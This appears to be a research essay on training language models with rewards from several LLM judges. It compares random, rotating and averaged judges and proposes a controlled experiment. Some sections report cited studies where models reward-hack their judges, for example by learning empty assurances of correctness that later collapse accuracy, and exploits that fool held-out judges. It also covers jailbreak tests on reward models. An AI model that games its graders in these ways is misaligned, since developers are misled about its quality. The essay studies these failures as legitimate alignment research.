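Borda counts don't reflect how strong a preference is. Suppose four judges score a fluent answer 8 and a plainer one 7, while the fifth notices a dangerous mistake in the fluent answer and scores it 1 and the plainer one 7. The plainer answer has the higher average score, 7 against 6.6, but the fluent one wins 80% of the pairwise labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average scores from comparisons alone. They also show that the reward model does rank responses by average score if the judges' deviations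 from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution, such as a normal one. A judge's preference for long answers violates independence, because it raises that judge's scores for all long responses.

Labels from randomly chosen judges also preserve disagreement that a majority vote would erase. If three of five judges prefer A to B, random labels favour A in about 60% of similar pairs, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If four of five prefer A, the gap is 1.39. Majority labels favour A every time in both cases, so the gap keeps growing until regularisation or the end of training stops it. The same is true of DPO.

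Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on Anthropic's human preference data, in which annotators had labelled half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both, without information about which instruction applied to each pair, did so 25.1% of the time. A pool that mixes strict and permissive judges could plausibly produce a similar compromise that matches none of the judges' standards.

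Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide range means the labels conflict for reasons the text doesn't explain. The model works with one label per pair, so it suits a random-judge dataset. In one version, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. In another version, ranking responses by the bottom of their range instead of the middle cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

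A developer who has recorded which judge gave each label can take a simpler approach: give the reward model the judge's name as an extra input, then average its predictions over all the judges. The judge is then no longer hidden context, and the developer decides how much weight each judge gets in the average.

### Why a random judge gives the same average update

Reinforcement learning can use the scores directly, without a reward model. If judge $k$ labels a group, and training centres the scores but doesn't rescale them, the group's update is

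$$g_k = \sum_j (s_{jk} - \bar{s}_k)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_j)$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(y_j)$ is the change to the model's parameters that makes response $j$ more likely. Drawing the judge at random from a pool of $K$ gives an average update of

$$\mathbb{E}[g_k] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sum_j (s_{jk} - \bar{s}_k)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_j)$$

$$= \sum_j \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_{jk} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \bar{s}_k\right)\nabla \log \pi(y_j)$$

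The last line is the update from a full panel that averages its scores. On average, a random judge therefore moves the model in the same direction as the panel, with a fraction of the calls per group.

The individual updates are noisier. For one direction of the update, let $V$ be the variance of the panel's update between groups, $T$ the extra variance from using one judge instead of the average, and $\sigma^2$ the variance from noise in a single judge's calls. With $K$ calls, a panel can label one group and a random-judge design can label $K$ groups, which gives

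$$V_{\text{panel}} = V + \frac{\sigma^2}{K} \qquad V_{\text{random}} = \frac{V + T + \sigma^2}{K}$$

The random design has the lower variance if $(K-1)V > T$. With five judges, the panel has the lower variance only if the choice of judge adds more than four times as much variance as the choice of group. That seems unlikely when the prompts cover many subjects. But the random design needs five times as many groups, and the model in training has to write all their responses.

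Rotating the judges helps more in reinforcement learning than with a large fixed dataset, because each training step may use only a few groups. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues used eight prompts, and so eight groups, per step. If the judge for each group were picked at random from five, a given judge would label none of the groups in 17% of steps and three or more in 20%. With rotation, each judge would label one or two groups in every step.

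The equality is exact only for a single plain update. GRPO limits how far one step can change the model, and common optimisers rescale each update by the size of recent ones. Random judging and averaging could therefore produce different models over a whole training run.

### Dividing by the standard deviation breaks the equality

Standard GRPO also divides each group's centred scores by their standard deviation. The next table compares the two designs with and without that step, for three responses and two judges, X and Y.

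| Response | X's score | Y's score | Centred only, either design | Divided, average over random judges | Divided, full panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 1.83 | 0.26 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | −0.17 | −0.35 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | −1.67 | 0.09 | −1.16 |

With centring alone, both designs give the same average. After the division, the panel pushes the model strongly away from response 3, while random judging pushes it slightly towards that response. Judge Y's scores span only one point, but the division gives that spread as much influence as the eight-point spread in judge X's scores.

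A panel can produce the random design's average by standardising each judge's scores within the group before adding them up. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a small judge model with several reward functions, combines its rewards this way and then rescales the total across the whole batch. Standardising gives the judges equal influence, which is desirable if Y simply uses a narrow part of the scale but mostly amplifies noise if Y judges the three responses to be about equally good.

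Dividing each judge's scores by a fixed number, as in per-judge calibration, avoids the problem because the divisor no longer depends on the group. Random judging then again has the same average as a panel that uses the same scaling. Another option is to centre the rewards without dividing them, as Rentschler and Roberts (2026) do in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, because a divisor that depends on the group gives questions different weights according to their difficulty.

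### What two judges taught that one did not

Liu and colleagues' study, the source of RaRE, compares training on one judge's scores with training on two. In the single-judge runs, the model's HealthBench scores varied with the judge, and the length of its answers shows how it picked up the judge's preferences. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, its answers averaged 1,610 characters before training, 3,016 after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 4,742 after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The share of answers with at least 4,000 characters rose from 4% before training to 97% after training with GPT-OSS-120B.

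The two-judge runs paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with either Gemini or GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini graded all the HealthBench answers, and Liu and colleagues later regraded some of them with GLM-5.3-Flash, which wasn't used in the training.

| Scores used in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
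| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | |
| The same, dropping disagreements | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | |
| The same, dropping disagreements | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.307, much closer to the weaker judge's result than to the stronger one's. A random draw from the same two judges would probably score about the same, since its average update is similar.

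The largest gains came from dropping responses on which the judges disagreed. A response was dropped if its two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Training replaced its reward with the average of the remaining responses in the group, so its advantage was zero and it had no effect on the update. With Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, this removed about 5% of the responses and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. The best configuration also weighted each judge by its confidence, estimated from the probabilities it gave to the possible ratings.

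There are several reasons to be cautious about the dropping rule. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the grader, the model trained on labels from Gemini and DeepSeek with dropping scored below the one trained on labels from DeepSeek alone. When DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini gave plain whole-number ratings, dropping their disagreements led to a score of 0.295, worse than with either judge alone. Scores also varied erratically with the threshold. On the 1,000-question sample, training on labels from Gemini and DeepSeek gave a score of 0.314 without dropping, 0.273 when the rule removed 2% of responses, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. It's hard to see why removing 2% would hurt and removing 5% would help, so part of this is probably variation between training runs. The margins of error on HealthBench don't include that variation, because they come from resampling the test questions.

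Liu and colleagues trained five models per configuration and tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Models trained on labels from the best pair of judges scored 0.412, and those trained on labels from the best single judge scored 0.406. The difference was not statistically significant.

The dropping rule may also remove responses only because one judge is more lenient than the other. In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the rule removed 25% of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those removed. GPT-4o-mini was the more lenient judge, and the rule compares raw ratings, so it counts a difference in leniency as disagreement. Subtracting each judge's average rating first would reduce these mistaken removals.

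A developer can't apply the rule to a random-judge dataset, because each response has only one score. They could apply it to the groups in an overlap sample, but covering the whole dataset would double the number of calls. The second judge may be worth its price even if it only filters, though the gain from filtering alone was small. When GPT-4o-mini supplied every reward and DeepSeek only detected disagreements, the score was 0.342, compared with 0.339 for GPT-4o-mini alone and 0.364 for the best pair. Most of the improvement came from using both judges' scores.

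### How twelve verdicts removed a category

A judge's mistakes matter most when they affect a whole type of question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". The study covers 814 training runs.

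At their usual threshold, the judges accepted many wrong answers, and the models learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. In the strictest setting, the judges accepted only the 35% of answers they were most confident in. One of these strict judges rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered almost every question about the capitals of present-day countries.

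In a set of 750 training questions, Yue and Vance then changed only those 12 verdicts by hand, to match another judge's rejections.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | By Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

With a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as an answer key would, changing the 12 verdicts raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90%. When Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know", Llama named about 95% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it had not lost that knowledge.

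The trained models also exaggerated differences in their judges' verdicts. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, while the model trained on its verdicts refused 89% and 5%, respectively.

A majority vote of five judges did not stop the models from learning to refuse. Set to the same strictness, the vote rejected 11 of the 12 answers for Qwen and 10 for Llama. After training, Qwen refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals and Llama refused 95%. The judges came from different companies but often rejected the same correct answers. In the main dataset, when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

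Yue and Vance didn't train with randomly drawn judges, but we can roughly estimate from their counts how many answers such judges would reject. For Llama, the four strict judges rejected 11, 10, 9 and 8 of the 12 answers, so drawing one of them at random for each question would reject 9.5 on average. That is almost as many as the majority vote rejected, and far more than the four rejections that were enough to remove most of the category.

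Random assignment would do better if only one judge had the doubt. If one of five judges rejected all 12 answers and the others rejected none, random assignment would produce 2.4 rejections on average, and four or more about 21% of the time. A majority vote would produce none. Rotating the judges within the category would limit rejections to three, but few developers would think of former states as a category in advance. The estimate also assumes that each question keeps its judge, but developers usually train on a question several times and could draw a new judge each time.

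Mistakes about single answers did much less damage. A judge rewarded its own model's wrong answers to training questions 34 percentage points more often than other judges would have, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Comparing effects on new and old questions shows which kinds of error spread:

| What the grader rewarded or rejected | Effect on new questions, as a share of the effect on training questions |
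|---|---|
| Wrong answers that one judge accepts | 9% |
| Wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Long answers | 67% |
| Visible types of question | 77–87% |

A model is best at learning patterns in a judge's labels that it can recognise from the question or answer. A preference for longer answers is one such pattern, so the differences that matter most when assigning judges are also the ones a model learns most easily.

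The overall figures wouldn't have revealed the lost category. Models trained by the strict judges refused 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained on random rejections and refused equally often overall. Yue and Vance recommend running the judge on the untrained model's consistent answers and counting the rejections for each type of question before training. The experiments cover short factual answers and fairly small models. In one attempt at a refusal task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it is unclear whether longer answers produce the same effect.

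Errors also cluster within a response group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used rule-based programs to check groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Differences in problem difficulty may explain part of this correlation, which was high for answers written as intervals or square roots and near zero for answers with units. If language-model judges behave similarly, a judge that is biased against one format will often mark down the whole group, and comparing scores within the group won't reveal the mistake.

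### Is a changing judge harder to exploit?

During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to give responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Changing the judge should make this harder, because a trick that works on one judge may fail on the next. *AgentTune* varies the judge's prompt for this reason, but it also uses a fixed rule to cap the score at 0.2 when an answer shares no words with the documents it should be based on.

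Changing judges dilutes a trick but may not make it unprofitable. Suppose one of five judges adds 5 points to any answer that ends with a confident summary, and each of the others takes off half a point. With the first judge alone, the summary earns 5 points. With a random judge it earns

$$\frac{5 - 4 \times 0.5}{5} = 0.6$$

points on average, so the model still has a reason to learn it, only more slowly. The trick stops paying when the other judges take off more than 1.25 points each. A panel that uses the median score would remove the incentive immediately, because four of its five scores go down. If all five judges liked the summary, none of these designs would help.

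The model must also be unable to predict which judge it will get. If each topic has its own judge, the model can learn a different trick for each topic. Fixed assignments also carry a risk, though a smaller one, when training repeats the same prompts. In Yue and Vance's runs with a lenient judge, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 percentage points after the first repeat of a question and by 24 to 28 points by the fifth time the question was used. Drawing a new judge on each pass would make it harder for the model to memorise what one judge accepts.

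Rentschler and Roberts tested whether several judges could prevent reward hacking. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, rewarding it with the log-probability that a judge said "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

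They then averaged the rewards from four judges, which were the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had learned phrasing that most of the judges accepted. Picking one of the four judges at random gives the same reward on average, so it would probably have led to the same collapse, with noisier rewards.

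Giving the judge the correct answer for 1% of the training questions largely prevented the collapse, and giving it for 10% kept accuracy stable. A small amount of outside information therefore helped more than adding three judges did. This is easy in mathematics because the answers are known. For essays or advice, the nearest equivalent would be a set of responses that people have checked.

Tricks can also work on judges that took no part in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small Qwen judges on labels from GPT-OSS-120B and then used them to train other models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against one of these judges learned a misleading pattern of answers that also earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B. The pattern also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to that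 of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The result is weaker evidence about a pool of unrelated models, because GPT-OSS-120B had shaped the small judge and OpenAI made both of the larger judges.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why averaging stops helping. They divide a judge's error on a response into a part $c$ that all judges share and a part $u$ that is specific to the judge. If the two parts are independent, and the judge-specific errors are independent of each other and equally large, the average of $J$ judges has an error variance of

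$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

while the expected disagreement between the judges is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

The second formula does not include the shared error, so judges can agree closely and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that this error cannbe detected from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better.

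Searching through more responses makes the error worse. If a model writes $K$ responses and the judges pick the best, and the judges' offsets average to zero, the expected amount by which they overrate the winner is at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(\bar{e})\,\ln K}$$

for normally distributed errors. Suppose the shared and judge-specific errors each have a variance of 0.5. With 32 responses, the limit is 2.63 points for one judge, 2.04 for five judges and 1.86 for an unlimited number. A random judge has the same limit as a fixed one here, because only one judge picks each winner. Its errors can average out later, when the model trains on many groups, but the individual label is no better.

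In a test with 120 mathematics problems and 32 candidate answers to each, a panel of five judges reduced this overrating compared with single judges. The panel also picked a correct answer more often, by 2.8 percentage points (margin 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average at picking correct answers. The test supports using a panel to select responses, but it didn't involve reinforcement learning, and a small DPO trial in the same paper was inconclusive.

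These experiments support a limited version of the claim, that changing judges should weaken a trick that works on only one of them. It probably won't stop a model from finding errors that most of the pool shares, and static tests suggest that such errors are common.

### The missing experiment

A literature search up to December 2026 found no controlled study that trains models on fixed, random and averaged labels from the same prompted language models. The closest comparison found is *LASeR* (2024), which trains language models using several reward models. Its method learns during training which reward model to use for which prompts. *LASeR* compares this method with using the best single reward model, choosing one at random, following a fixed sequence and combining them all in several ways, and reports an advantage over both fixed and random selection. Reward models may make different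 errors from prompted judges.

The missing experiment could start with 10,000 groups of four responses and five judges from different model families. Each judge would rank every group once, which would take 50,000 calls and cost about $500 with the five models priced earlier. The researcher could then build all the datasets below from those labels, so that the prompts, responses and individual verdicts are identical.

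| Training set | Groups | Labels used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge, one set for each of the five | 10,000 | 10,000 | Shows the range between judges |
| Random judge | 10,000 | 10,000 | Tests mixing judges |
| Rotating judges | 10,000 | 10,000 | Tests exact balance |
| Full panel, equal calls | 2,000 | 10,000 | Tests better labels against more groups |
| Random judge on the panel's groups | 2,000 | 2,000 | Isolates the effect of label quality |
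| Full panel on every group | 10,000 | 50,000 | Shows what four more calls per group add |

The comparison needs repeated training runs. If final test scores for runs of the same design have a standard deviation of 1 point, an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two designs requires about 16 runs of each. Ten datasets would need 160 runs. Yue and Vance's 814 runs took about 2,160 hours on L4 GPUs, which are relatively inexpensive, so an experiment of this size is feasible with small models. Each run of the random design should use a new assignment of judges, because the experiment also measures the effect of chance in the assignment.

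Judges from the pool shouldn't grade the results. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini graded the model it had trained more generously than GLM-5.3-Flash did, while the two graders nearly agreed on the DeepSeek-trained model. One outside judge isn't enough, because Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single quality measure can't be distinguished from an error that the whole pool shares. The experiment should use at least two held-out judges from other families, plus human comparisons and some questions with known answers. With 1,000 human comparisons between two designs, the margin of error on the win rate is about 3 percentage points.

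The researcher should also report answer length and refusal rate for each type of question, since an average can hide a failure on one type. The random design should be compared with both the average fixed judge and the best one.

A second stage should repeat the comparison with reinforcement learning, because a model can learn to exploit its judges only if they keep scoring its new responses. The researcher could plant a known flaw, such as a two-point bonus for a particular closing phrase, first in one judge and then in all five. Counting how often the phrase appears as training continues would show how much each design reduces the effect of a flaw in one judge, and whether any design limits the effect of a flaw that all five share.
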